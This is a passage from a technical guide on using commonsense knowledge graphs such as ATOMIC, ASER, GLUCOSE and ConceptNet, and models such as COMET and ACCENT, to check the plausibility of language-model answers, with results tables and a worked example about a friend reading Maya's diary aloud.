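The program finds short clauses, such as "I am hungry", that fit set grammatical patterns. It then uses words like "because", "so" and "but" to work out how the clauses relate. "I am hungry, so I eat" would produce a Result edge. There are 14 such relations, including Reason, Result, Condition and Precedence. A fifteenth, Co-Occurrence, only records that two clauses appeared in the same sentence, and it accounts for almost two thirds of the edges.

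ASER also counts how often each clause and edge appears. "Dog barks" occurs 14,998 times and "cat barks" 6 times, which fits common sense. To test the counts more widely, Zhang and colleagues showed people pairs of clauses that differed by one word, with one clause at least five times as frequent as the other. People found the more frequent clause more plausible in more than 70% of the pairs. The exceptions often involved a rare word. For example, "I eat avocado" is less frequent than "I eat apple", but only because people mention avocados less.

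The counts also give a probability for each tail:

> Pr(tail | head, relation) = weight of this edge / total weight of all edges with the same head and relation

This number can mislead a checker. Zhang and colleagues list a probability of 1.00 for "I have free time" as the result of "I am a programmer". By the formula, 1.00 means only that ASER has no other result for that head, and a single sentence could produce that value. A checker should look at the raw counts too.

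Raters found that about 80% of ASER's edges correctly represented the relation in the original sentence. Hwang and colleagues used a different test. A sentence can say that one thing led to another even if the connection is unusual, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many edges are plausible in general.

ASER is most useful for claims about causes, results and order in everyday events, especially when the curated graphs don't cover them. Its relations are too broad for claims about motives, because a Result edge can lead to a feeling, a wish or an accident. *DISCOS* (2021) describes how to convert such edges into ATOMIC's format, so that "I am hungry" with the result "I have lunch" becomes a statement about what PersonX wants.

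### GLUCOSE: explanations tied to a story

A weakness of ATOMIC is that it mixes different situations under one event. *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "PersonX arrives the next day". ATOMIC lists going on vacation and attending a reunion as intentions, and getting time to relax and meeting friends as effects. It doesn't record that relaxing goes with the vacation and meeting friends with the reunion, so an answer that paired relaxing with the reunion could still match one entry for the intention and another for the effect.

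GLUCOSE avoids this by tying each explanation to a short story. In one story, a car turns in front of a boy called Gage, who turns his bike sharply and falls off. Workers explained a chosen sentence from the story in up to ten ways, which Mostafazadeh and colleagues call dimensions. Five concern what came before:

- an event that caused it
- an emotion or basic drive
- a location
- a possession
- some other attribute

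The other five cover the same topics for what came after.

For each dimension, workers wrote a statement about the story and a general rule. For Gage's motive, the statement is that wanting safety caused him to turn his bike, and the rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something that is dangerous. The words "that is dangerous" add a condition to the rule, and an ATOMIC triple has no separate place for such a condition.

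GLUCOSE has about 335,000 pairs of statements and rules from 4,881 stories. It suits answers about a sequence of events, including events that nobody intended. ATOMIC is weak on unintended events because its original relations are all about PersonX or other people. GLUCOSE also covers changes of place and ownership, such as someone owning a gift after receiving it.

Its main limit is that Mostafazadeh and colleagues chose five-sentence stories with language suited to children aged five to eight, so it probably contains little about office politics or divorce.

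### Cyc: rules for a reasoning program

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense as formal logic. Its staff entered most of the rules by hand, and a program called an inference engine combines them to reach new conclusions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) emphasise that the engine can show every step of an argument and where each rule came from. Most of the rules are true only by default, and Cyc can restrict a rule to a context. For example, standing up to cheer is a sign of approval at a football game but not in a lecture.

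In principle, this would suit the claim that An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah. Checking that claim requires a rule that combines a birth date with the date of a vote, which a triple can't express directly. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that reasoning in such an expressive logic is normally much too slow, which is why many systems use simpler knowledge graphs. They report that Cyc has ways around the problem, but Lenat was not a neutral judge of his own project.

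Few people can use Cyc for checking. Hwang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its research licence had ended and a commercial one cost over $1 million. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the response to Cyc outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

There was a free extract called OpenCyc, but it is a poor substitute. Sap and colleagues found only 0.42% of ATOMIC's events in it, and 99.8% of OpenCyc's relations dealt with categories, definitions or text formatting.

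### Which relation and graph to use for a claim

The table matches common types of claim to the relations most likely to help.

| Type of claim | Relation | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Why someone acted: "He called the police to report a crime" | xIntent; motivating emotion or drive | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020; GLUCOSE |
| How the person who acted feels | xReact | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020 |
| How someone else feels: "Maya felt humiliated" | oReact | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020 |
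| What someone will want to do next | xWant, oWant | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020 |
| What will happen to someone | xEffect, oEffect; Result | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020; ASER |
| What someone had to do first | xNeed; HasPrerequisite | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020; ConceptNet |
| What sort of person would do this | xAttr | ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020 |
| Why something did not happen | HinderedBy | ATOMIC 2020 |
| What caused an event that nobody intended | causing event; Reason | GLUCOSE; ASER |
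| Which of two events comes first | isBefore, isAfter; Precedence | ATOMIC 2020; ASER |
| What an object is for | ObjectUse; UsedFor | ATOMIC 2020; ConceptNet |
| Where an object usually is | AtLocation | ATOMIC 2020, ConceptNet |
| Who has something afterwards | change of possession | GLUCOSE |
| A rule that combines several conditions | logical rule | Cyc, for those with access |

If a claim fits several rows, the more specific relation is usually better. "She brought an umbrella because it was raining" could go under Reason in ASER, but the rain explains the umbrella only because she wanted to stay dry. Adding that step makes it a claim about an intention, which ATOMIC covers better.

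### Why looking up the exact words nearly always fails

Even with the right graph and relation, a checker can't simply search for the words of the answer. Suppose it turns the claim about Maya's friend into this triple:

> (PersonX reads PersonY's diary aloud at a party, xIntent, to comfort PersonY)

An exact lookup only works if ATOMIC has the same head and the same tail, word for word.

The head is unlikely to match. ATOMIC has about 24,000 base events, for which Sap and colleagues chose common phrases and replaced rare details with blanks. People tend to ask about events with such details, and in Maya's case the diary and the party are what make the question interesting.

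The tail is a problem too, because a worker who had the same idea might have written "to cheer her up" or "to make PersonY feel better". Only 47,356 of ATOMIC's 309,515 distinct phrases appear more than once, even though workers answered the same questions about the same events. An outside system is therefore unlikely to match the wording by chance.

Few pairs of phrases are linked, either. *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context* (2019) gives a density of 0.000009 for the part of ATOMIC used to train models, which means that about nine in every million possible links exist. *Dense-ATOMIC* (2022) points out that many links between events are missing, which makes it hard to follow a chain of consequences. For example, a checker might find a link from an insult to humiliation but none from humiliation to leaving the room.

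Tidying the wording helps a little. ATOMIC's heads are full sentences, such as "PersonX says sorry", while its tails are often fragments, such as "to say sorry". *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes adding the missing subjects, which merged 3.7% of the phrases. The researchers then used a language model to represent each phrase as a list of numbers and merged phrases with almost the same meaning. This merged another 20% and raised the average number of links per phrase by about a quarter. The similarity threshold was strict (0.95 out of 1), so looser paraphrases probably stayed separate.

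ConceptNet has shorter phrases, but small differences in wording still matter. Version 5.5 stores "drive" and "driving" as separate terms. The entry that a car is used for driving is under "driving", and the entry that you need a licence is under "drive". A program that looks up only "drive" will miss the car entry unless it also follows the link between the two forms.

Perhaps the best evidence comes from Mostafazadeh and colleagues, who searched ATOMIC and ConceptNet for GLUCOSE's general rules. These rules explain everyday events, so searching for them is similar to searching for the claims in an answer. The search was also lenient. It compared only the main verbs, allowed approximate matches, and then kept any result that shared more than half its words with the rule. Even so, for any one dimension, it found at most 7.8% of the rules in ATOMIC and at most 1.9% in ConceptNet. For emotions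 caused by an event, the figures were 1.8% and 0%.

A lookup therefore usually fails for both good and bad claims. To give a useful verdict, the checker has to compare meanings instead of wordings and generate inferences for events missing from the graph.

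## Getting inferences about events the graph does not contain

COMET, a language model trained on a common-sense graph, is the usual tool for events that ATOMIC lacks, such as someone reading a friend's diary aloud at a party. *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (2019) points out that COMET accepts events in any wording, so the user doesn't have to match them to existing entries.

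### How COMET produces a tail

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, started from GPT, an early language model that had already learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. They continued its training on about 710,000 ATOMIC triples. Each triple became one sequence, made up of the words of the head, a marker for the relation and the words of the tail. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which here counted only the tail:

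> loss = − Σ log P(word | head, relation, earlier words of the tail)

The sum is over the words of the tail. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each word the crowd worker wrote. After training, a user supplies a head and a relation, and the model generates the tail.

One event that ATOMIC's split kept out of the training data is "PersonX gives PersonY some pills". A query about the intention works like this:

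1. The program joins the event and the marker xIntent into one input.
2. COMET assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the tail.
3. The program adds a likely word to the input and asks for the next one, until the model signals the end of the tail.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word and gives one tail. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished tails at each step, so it gives several.

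As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the beam keeps two tails and "to" comes first with a probability of 0.9. The next word is "help" with a probability of 0.5 or "be" with 0.4, so the beam keeps "to help" (0.45) and "to be" (0.36). If "to help" then ends with a probability of 0.7, its total is 0.315. If "to be" continues with "helpful" at 0.6 and then ends, the total for "to be helpful" is 0.216. The program returns both, although they mean nearly the same thing. In Bosselut and colleagues' published sample, COMET's tail for this event was "to help", which a human judge found plausible.

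To check an answer about Maya, a checker would enter "PersonX reads PersonY's diary aloud" into COMET twice, once with xIntent for the friend's motive and once with oReact for Maya's feelings. It can then compare the tails COMET generates with the answer, or use COMET's probabilities to score the answer's own wording.

### More candidates, lower quality

A single tail covers only one possible motive, so a checker will usually want several. Bosselut and colleagues measured what this costs. Five crowd workers judged each tail for 100 test events:

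| Tails per query | All relations | xIntent | oReact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 77.5% | 89.6% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 73.8% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 63.6% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 56.5% | 68.3% | 37.7% |
| ATOMIC's own entries | 86.2% | 91.4% | 86.1% |

With ten candidates, more than four are implausible on average. The figures for other people's reactions are low partly because many events don't affect anyone else. The correct tail for those events is "none", and only one of the ten candidates can be "none".

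A longer list of candidate motives is more likely to include the one an answer gives, but also more likely to include implausible ones. If an answer matches only the tenth candidate, the match is weak support.

COMET's tails also tend to be generic. More than 90% of those it generated for the test events appeared in the training data, so it mostly attaches familiar ATOMIC phrases to new events. It may well generate a tail about the friend wanting to be mean, but it is less likely to generate one about her getting even with Maya for telling a secret.

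### The 2020 test and later models

Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ATOMIC 2020 and larger language models. They kept every head in the test set out of the training set, so COMET could not repeat tails from its training data for the same event. Each model generated one tail for each of 5,000 head-relation pairs, and crowd workers rated the results on the same plausibility scale as before.

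| Model | Examples from the graph | Parameters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET built on BART | About 1.08 million triples | 0.4 billion | 84.5% |
| GPT-3 | Five per relation, in the prompt | 175 billion | 73.0% |
| COMET built on GPT2-XL | About 1.08 million triples | 1.5 billion | 72.5% |
| GPT2-XL | None | 1.5 billion | 36.6% |

The gap could be large. For HinderedBy, the relation for obstacles, raters accepted 1.3% of GPT2-XL's tails and 85% of those from COMET built on BART. GPT2-XL had trained on eight million web pages, which must have mentioned plenty of obstacles, so it probably scored low because it failed to identify the task from the prompt.

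The quality of the graph mattered too. When Hwang and colleagues trained BART on TransOMCS, the error-filled graph extracted from web text, raters accepted only 23.8% of the tails it generated for that graph's test events.

These results are out of date. *CANDLE* (2024), which describes a method for expanding ATOMIC with language models, includes a later comparison on the ATOMIC 2020 test set. Four experts judged 200 tails from each system. They accepted 78.5% of the tails from GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, when it was given no examples and 81.0% when it was given five. They accepted 76.5% from COMET built on GPT2-XL. With samples this small, gaps of less than about eight points could be chance, so the scores suggest that a general model had caught up with this version of COMET. The 81.0% can't be compared directly with BART's 84.5% because different people rated the two systems.

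A smaller general model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored only 48.5% without examples and 65.5% with five. General models have improved greatly since then, so a current one would probably score higher.

The comparison also shows, as CommonWhy did, that an answer's similarity to reference answers can differ from its quality. Experts accepted about the same share of tails from GPT-3.5-turbo without examples as from COMET built on GPT2-XL. But on BLEU-1, which measures the words shared with the reference tails, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 11.8 and COMET scored 42.2, because COMET had learned to write in ATOMIC's style.

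### Does COMET's knowledge come from the graph?

The test events were missing from the training data, so COMET must have drawn on something else to interpret them. Hwang and colleagues therefore ask whether training on a graph teaches a language model new knowledge or mainly gives it an "interface", a way to express what it had already learned from text.

A small example from Bosselut and colleagues supports the second view. They also trained a version of COMET on ConceptNet, where the only training triple about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. The model still generated the triple that a mango is a fruit, while a version without GPT's earlier training on text generated one that a mango is a spice.

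Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more directly in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* by training language models on just three triples per relation, or 69 in total. The table combines their results with those of Hwang and colleagues.

| Language model | No examples | Three examples per relation | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | – | 75.7% | 86.4% |
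| GPT-3 | 39.9% | 71.7% (in the prompt) | – |
| GPT2-XL | 36.6% | 40.1% | 72.5% |
| BART | – | – | 84.5% |
| BART without earlier training on text | – | – | 54.9% |

Sixty-nine triples can't teach a model much about everyday life, so T5-11B must have learned from text most of what it needed to score 75.7%. GPT-3's rise from 39.9% to 71.7% is even clearer evidence of this, since examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights.

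But the graph also contributes to these inferences. GPT2-XL gained little from 69 triples but over 30 points from the full graph. BART reached 54.9% with no earlier training on text, so everything it used came from ATOMIC 2020. Some of its success may have come from tails such as "happy" that suit many events.

Da and colleagues also found that training changed the model's attention layers most. These layers control how a model combines the words in its input. The feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store much of their knowledge, hardly changed. This fits the interface view, but the analysis covered at most 300 examples per relation. Training on a million triples might alter the stored knowledge more.

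### When the checker and the answer share a source

If COMET's knowledge comes largely from text, its agreement with another language model's answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were trained on large collections of text and may have picked up the same mistakes.

Suppose the answering model gives a bad motive, and COMET accepts 20% of bad motives in general. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, COMET will accept this one 20% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, COMET will accept the motive every time, and the check will be worthless. Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Novels and advice columns, for example, might lead both to overestimate how often people read out diaries for revenge.

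This is the circularity problem, since a checker adds little if it shares its source with the answer. COMET is only partly circular because it was also trained on entries that people wrote for the graph. But nobody can tell from a single tail how much came from those entries and how much from the underlying language model.

In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write replies that each expressed one of 12 ATOMIC relations, then had the same models identify the relation behind each reply. GPT-4 ranked the right relation first for 24% of its own replies, against about 8% by chance. Giving GPT-3.5 an example from COMET before it wrote made almost no difference to the scores. No people rated the replies, so it is unclear whether the low scores reflect poor replies, poor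 judging or overlapping definitions of the relations, and adding more models would not settle this.

### ATOMIC-10x: a graph written by a language model

Language models can also use their everyday knowledge to write the graph. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to produce a graph called ATOMIC-10x. Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". This distillation is symbolic because the teacher's output is a set of written triples that people can read and filter.

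The method has four steps:

1. GPT-3 sees ten events from ATOMIC 2020 and writes new ones in the same style. This produced 165,000 events.
2. For each event and each of seven relations, a smaller version of GPT-3 writes ten tails. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples.
3. A second model, called the critic, estimates whether people would accept each triple. The researchers trained and tested it on 10,000 triples that crowd workers had labelled, then discarded triples with low scores.
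4. A student model, GPT2-XL, trains on the triples that remain.

Human raters judged samples at several filter settings:

| Graph | Triples | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| ATOMIC-10x, lightest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| ATOMIC-10x, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The critic removed awkward events, such as a person having a fire in the bath, and tails that contradict the event. In one rejected triple, someone who can't find his shirt is wearing a shirt as a result.

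The strictest filter also removed more than half of the acceptable triples, reducing them from about 5.1 million (78.5% of the 6.5 million in the unfiltered graph) to about 2.4 million. A missing entry in the filtered graph is therefore even weaker evidence against a claim, since the critic may have deleted it.

Raters accepted 87.5% of the student's tails for events from the ATOMIC 2020 test set, compared with 73.3% for its teacher, GPT-3, and 81.5% for a COMET model trained on the human-written graph. Without the critic's filtering, the student reached 78.4%, so the critic accounted for much of the gain over GPT-3. West and colleagues estimated that ATOMIC-10x cost about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for ATOMIC 2020.

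The seven relations cover PersonX's side of an event and what might hinder it, but not how other people react. To ask about Maya's feelings, a checker would have to make her PersonX, as in "PersonX hears a friend read PersonX's diary aloud", and use xReact. Checking against ATOMIC-10x also has a circularity problem. Its triples look like records made by people, but a language model wrote them, and people labelled only a small sample.

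### NovaCOMET: questions instead of fixed relations

Many answers don't fit fixed relations well. *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) replaced the head, relation and tail with a context, a question and an inference. A checker could then use the question "Why did the friend read the diary aloud?" without first choosing between xIntent and xReason.

OpenAI models generated the underlying graph, NovAtomic, for about $400. It has about 2.2 million entries and more than 800,000 different questions. Some of the most frequent questions, such as "What time is it?" and "What is the weather like?", are not useful for checking.

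NovaCOMET learned to fill in any hidden part of an entry, so it can work backwards from an inference and suggest a context that would fit it. If an answer claims that Maya's friend meant to comfort her, a checker could ask it what situation would make that likely, then see whether the question describes anything similar.

On ATOMIC 2020 prompts, human raters scored answers from different versions of NovaCOMET at 0.85 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flan-T5, a general model of similar size, scored 0.76. On questions about why characters in stories did things, NovaCOMET scored 0.92 to 0.93 and Flan-T5 scored 0.81. Each system answered only 100 prompts per test, and the comparison leaves out the much larger OpenAI models that generated NovaCOMET's training data.

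### Taking new triples from text

Knowledge-base population can also extend a graph, using text that people wrote. A program takes candidate triples from a large source such as ASER, a graph of events extracted from text, and a model classifies which ones are plausible common sense.

Most candidate triples are implausible. In *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023), experts labeled about 5,000 of them and found only about 22% plausible. Half of the set were candidates that an earlier model had rated at least 0.9 out of 1 for plausibility, but the experts accepted only 24% of these. Their standard was stricter than that of Hwang and colleagues, because one of two experts had to call the triple always or often true and the other at least sometimes true. Even so, a high score from a model is not enough to justify adding a triple.

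The weakness may come partly from how such models are trained, with triples from existing graphs as positive examples and random candidates missing from those graphs as negative examples. Some of the missing triples are true, but the training treats them as false.

Fang and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random plausible triple above a random implausible one. Guessing gives 50%. The best model reached 74.3%, COMET reached 70.3%, and ChatGPT, which was not trained on the task, reached 65.8%. The experts reached 94.1%, but this figure is inflated because their own ratings determined the correct labels.

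Fang and colleagues then added the accepted triples to COMET's training data. Its BLEU-1 score rose from 41.8 to at most 43.3. They did not ask people to rate the new tails, so this small gain is weak evidence that the new tails are more plausible.

### Stored graph, COMET or general model

The choice depends on whether a checker most needs a source it can cite, an inference about an unusual event, or independence from the model that wrote the answer.

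| Option | Traceable source | Coverage | Risk of circularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written graph, such as ATOMIC 2020 | An entry that a person wrote | Poor for unusual events | Lowest |
| Machine-written graph, such as ATOMIC-10x | An entry, but a model wrote it | Wider, though still limited | High |
| COMET trained on a human-written graph | None for a new tail | Any short event, fixed relations | Moderate |
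| Current general model | None, though it can write out reasons | Any event or question, with details | High, and highest if it also wrote the answer |

Even the human-written graph is not a fully independent check on a language model's answers. ATOMIC 2020 has been free to download for years, so recent models may have trained on it.

For most answers, it makes sense to look first for human-written entries about similar events, such as sharing someone's secret or embarrassing a friend in public. If they support the claim, the checker can show them to a reader. COMET can supply missing inferences when the event is short and fits one of its relations. A general model is better when the details matter, such as whether Maya had asked her friend to read out the funny parts, because COMET was trained on brief events with few such details. The checker should record which method produced each inference,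 so that a reader doesn't mistake a model's suggestion for a human-written entry.

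## Checking an answer against ATOMIC: extract, query, compare

COMET generates the inferences people would expect from an event, and a checker can compare them with what an answer claims. *ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) does this for chatbot replies. It extracts triples from a reply, queries COMET with the head and relation of each triple, and measures how similar the reply's tail is to the tails COMET generates.

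### Counting links between words

A simpler method is to count a graph's links between the words of a reply and the words that came before it. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) did this with ConceptNet in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*. Their program picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each turn, reduces them to dictionary forms and looks for triples that connect a word in the reply with an earlier word. If one speaker wants to find a doctor and the other mentions a specialist, the triple "specialist is a type of doctor" counts as a link. It also counts links that pass through one other concept.

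A small neural network then combines these counts with the length of the reply and with scores from DialoGPT, a language model for conversation. It was trained on about 2,100 replies that people had rated from 1 to 10 for common sense. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.21, compared with 0.12 using the graph features alone and 0.06 using DialoGPT's scores alone.

The main weakness is that a link shows only that two words are related. "The doctor examined the patient" and "The patient examined the doctor" contain the same words, so they get the same count. In Maya's case, the doubtful claim might raise the count, because "friend" and "comfort" are closely related. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores phrases and word senses.

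### Extracting triples from the answer

ACCENT works with whole events, so it can distinguish who did what to whom. It uses 12 of ATOMIC 2020's relations: the nine from the original ATOMIC, HinderedBy, isAfter, and HasSubEvent, which links an event to a smaller event within it. Ghazarian and colleagues left out Causes and xReason because both are rare, and isBefore because swapping its head and tail turns it into isAfter.

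Each relation has its own prompt. The xIntent prompt, for example, instructs a language model to find an event in the text and a second event that shows PersonX's intent for the first. The model writes the two events in a fixed format, or "None" if it doesn't find the relation.

Both events can come from the reply, or one can come from the turn before it. Maya's case needs a pair that spans the two turns, because the diary is in the question and the humiliation in the answer.

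The extraction model is T5-base, with 223 million parameters. It learned the task from 307 triples that crowd workers wrote, 20 to 37 per relation, plus five examples per relation where the right output was "None". In the published pseudocode, each prompt yields at most one triple, so a reply can yield at most 12. If an answer gave two motives, ACCENT would check only one.

### Querying COMET and computing the score

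For a triple (h, r, t), ACCENT gives the head h and the relation r to COMET, which uses beam search to generate ten candidate tails. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turns the claimed tail t and each candidate into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a phrase's meaning. ACCENT compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The compatibility score is the highest similarity between the claimed tail and any candidate:

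> f(h, r, t) = max cos(embed(t), embed(tᵢ)), for i = 1 to 10

Here tᵢ is the i-th candidate. Taking the highest value makes sense because an act can have many reasonable motives and a claim only has to match one of them. The reply's score is the average of its triples' scores. If the extraction model finds no triples, the reply gets 0.5.

Measuring only how similar an answer is to the question, without using COMET, can miss that an on-topic explanation doesn't explain anything. *CLEAR-3K* (2025), a test of whether one statement explains another, found that language models tend to mistake similarity for explanation when both statements are true. "Maya kept her diary in a drawer" resembles the question about her diary, but it doesn't explain why she left. ACCENT reduces this problem by comparing a claimed consequence with expected consequences.

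In one of Ghazarian and colleagues' examples, a speaker says they had an accident and the chatbot calls it "the most beautiful thing". ACCENT scored the reply 0.23, and the human rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27. A sensible reply about preparing for a half marathon got 0.61 from ACCENT and 0.80 from people.

ACCENT's scores are not probabilities, and they can fall close together. People rated a reply about being fired for a mistake at 0.80 and a muddled one about winter at 0.40, but ACCENT, using triples that people had extracted, scored them 0.66 and 0.56. A score of 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning, and choosing a threshold requires examples that people have labelled.

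One claim can also count several times, as in the reply about being fired. People extracted three triples from that reply, under xEffect, isAfter and HasSubEvent, all connecting the same mistake with the same dismissal. A checker should merge such duplicates before averaging.

### Scoring the answer about Maya

Suppose extraction works perfectly and produces one triple for each of the three claims. All three have the head "PersonX reads PersonY's diary aloud", where PersonX is the friend and PersonY is Maya. The candidates and similarities in this table are invented:

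| Claim | Relation and claimed tail | Closest candidate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya felt humiliated | oReact, humiliated | embarrassed | 0.82 |
| Maya wanted to get away | oWant, to get away | to leave the party | 0.74 |
| Her friend meant to comfort her | xIntent, to comfort PersonY | to make people laugh | 0.21 |

The average is (0.82 + 0.74 + 0.21) / 3 = 0.59. Three claims scoring 0.59 each would have the same average, so the minimum, 0.21, is better for detecting a bad claim. Its row in the table shows which sentence to question.

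A score as low as 0.21 means that none of the ten candidates resembles comfort. That is a reason for someone to look at the claim, but it doesn't prove that the friend had another motive.

### When to use the average and when to use the minimum

Averaging the claim scores works well when a developer wants to know which of two systems usually gives more sensible answers, because one odd score has little influence. The minimum score is better for finding any claim that a reader should doubt.

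The choice between the average and the minimum score matters more for longer answers. If Maya's answer had nine good claims averaging 0.78 along with the bad one, its average would be 0.72, but its minimum would still be 0.21.

Research on factual checking supports using the average to judge overall quality. *SummaC* (2021), a method for finding inconsistencies between a summary and its source, compared the minimum, mean and maximum at two stages. The best combination took the maximum over source sentences and then the mean over summary sentences, the same pattern as in ACCENT. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the correlation with overall factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

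That second result is weaker evidence against the minimum than it seems, because the researchers defined a response's overall factuality as the average of its claims' grades, which favours a score that is also an average. They note that the minimum may be better in high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters most. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating chatbots, uses a rule of this kind and counts a whole response as inaccurate if any claim in it is unsupported.

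A strict rule that flags an answer for a single low-scoring claim causes false alarms. Suppose a checker wrongly gives one in ten sound claims a score low enough to flag, and these mistakes are independent. It would flag 27% of answers with three claims, all of them sound, and 88% of answers with twenty sound claims.

Bad extraction makes this worse, because the lowest score may belong to a triple that doesn't match the answer. Before the checker reports a flag, a person or a separate model should confirm that the triple matches the text. It also helps to show the reader the triple and COMET's candidates along with the score.

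### How well ACCENT agrees with people

Ghazarian and colleagues built a dataset called DECO to test the method. It contains 300 replies from three chatbots (DialoGPT, PLATO-2 and DiSCoL), with 200 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers dropped replies that were very short, contained only questions or were mere courtesies. Three crowd workers rated each remaining reply from 1 to 5 for how sensibly its events fit together.

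The Spearman correlation between one worker's ratings and the average of the other two was 0.578. People therefore disagree quite often about such replies, which limits how well any checker can do.

A second test used 100 replies from ConTurE, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For comparison, Ghazarian and colleagues ran several other automatic metrics:

- FED is a general dialogue metric based on DialoGPT, and the test used its scores for whether a reply is appropriate and whether it is understandable.
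- Two neural networks, one built on BART and one on COMET, learned to predict the human ratings directly.
- The researchers rebuilt Zhou and colleagues' metric themselves because its code wasn't public.

| Metric | DECO | ConTurE |
|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Network built on COMET | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Network built on BART | 0.15 | -0.09 |
| Zhou and colleagues' metric | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| FED, understandable | -0.07 | -0.04 |
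| FED, appropriate | -0.10 | -0.04 |

The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings. ACCENT did best on both sets, but 0.30 is weak agreement. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means ACCENT puts two random replies in the same order as people do about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test sets are also small. With 100 replies, a measured correlation of 0.30 could reflect a true value between about 0.1 and 0.5, so ACCENT's lead over the network built on COMET may be partly due to chance. ACCENT ranked the three chatbots in the same order as people did, but with only three systems, a random ranking would match one time in six.

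The network built on COMET had access to the same learned knowledge as ACCENT but did worse, especially on ConTurE. Writing out triples and candidates therefore appears to help, besides making the verdict easier to inspect. But the network had only 200 rated replies to learn from, and more training data might have changed the result.

The mistakes of current chatbots may also be harder for ACCENT to catch, because they are probably subtler than those of the older chatbots in DECO. One DECO reply reads, "I also like to paint, I just need an oxygen mask," which few current systems would write. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) point out in *Soda-Eval* that most dialogue benchmarks assess older chatbots. They found that replies generated by GPT-3.5 were usually fluent and relevant, but had recurring problems with coherence and common sense.

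### Extraction is the weakest step

To find out how much each part contributes, Ghazarian and colleagues replaced or removed parts of ACCENT one at a time:

| Version | DECO | ConTurE |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACCENT | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Triples extracted by people | 0.42 | – |
| No triples that span two turns | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| No triples from the reply alone | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Events and relations from ASER's extractor | 0.14 | 0.00 |
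| COMET's probability for the claimed tail instead of similarity | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| KG-BERT, a trained triple classifier, instead of COMET | 0.13 | 0.19 |

When people extracted the triples, the correlation on DECO rose from 0.30 to 0.42, so a better extraction model is the most obvious improvement. But even with perfect extraction, ACCENT would fall well short of perfect agreement with people, because the comparison with COMET also introduces errors.

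Triples that span two turns also mattered a great deal, because many replies are sensible by themselves but wrong for the conversation, like the cheerful reaction to an accident. Someone checking answers should therefore always give the extraction model the question as well as the answer.

Comparing the claimed tail with COMET's candidates worked better than scoring it by COMET's own probability. When Ghazarian and colleagues repeated the comparison with human-extracted triples, similarity reached 0.42 and probability reached 0.25. They suggest that the probabilities are hard to compare across relations. In the reply about winter, the probability for one relation was about 27 times that for another, while the similarities ranged only from 0.39 to 0.69.

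The researchers also measured extraction separately, against 467 triples that people had written for the 100 DECO test replies. Precision was 31.4% and recall was 55.0%, so for every 100 relations that people found in the replies, the model found 55 and reported about 120 others that people hadn't found.

These figures measure only whether the model was right that a relation was present, so a triple with the correct relation but the wrong events would still count as a success. A keyword search of ATOMIC 2020, which tends to return many triples for any text, had almost the same precision (29.9%) and much higher recall (96.3%). ACCENT can't use that search because the search returns only sensible triples already in the graph and would never reveal a bad claim. T5-base also wrote events whose wording was closer to what people wrote.

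Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Three people who judged whether extracted triples were valid agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49), and one sentence can often fit several relations.

Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues found further evidence of this difficulty. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write replies that each expressed one of the 12 relations, and ACCENT ranked the intended relation first for 8 to 9% of them, no better than chance. ACCENT is meant to score plausibility, not identify relations, so this result doesn't make its scores worthless. But it is a reason to check a triple's relation label against the text before trusting it.

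### How to recognise the main failures

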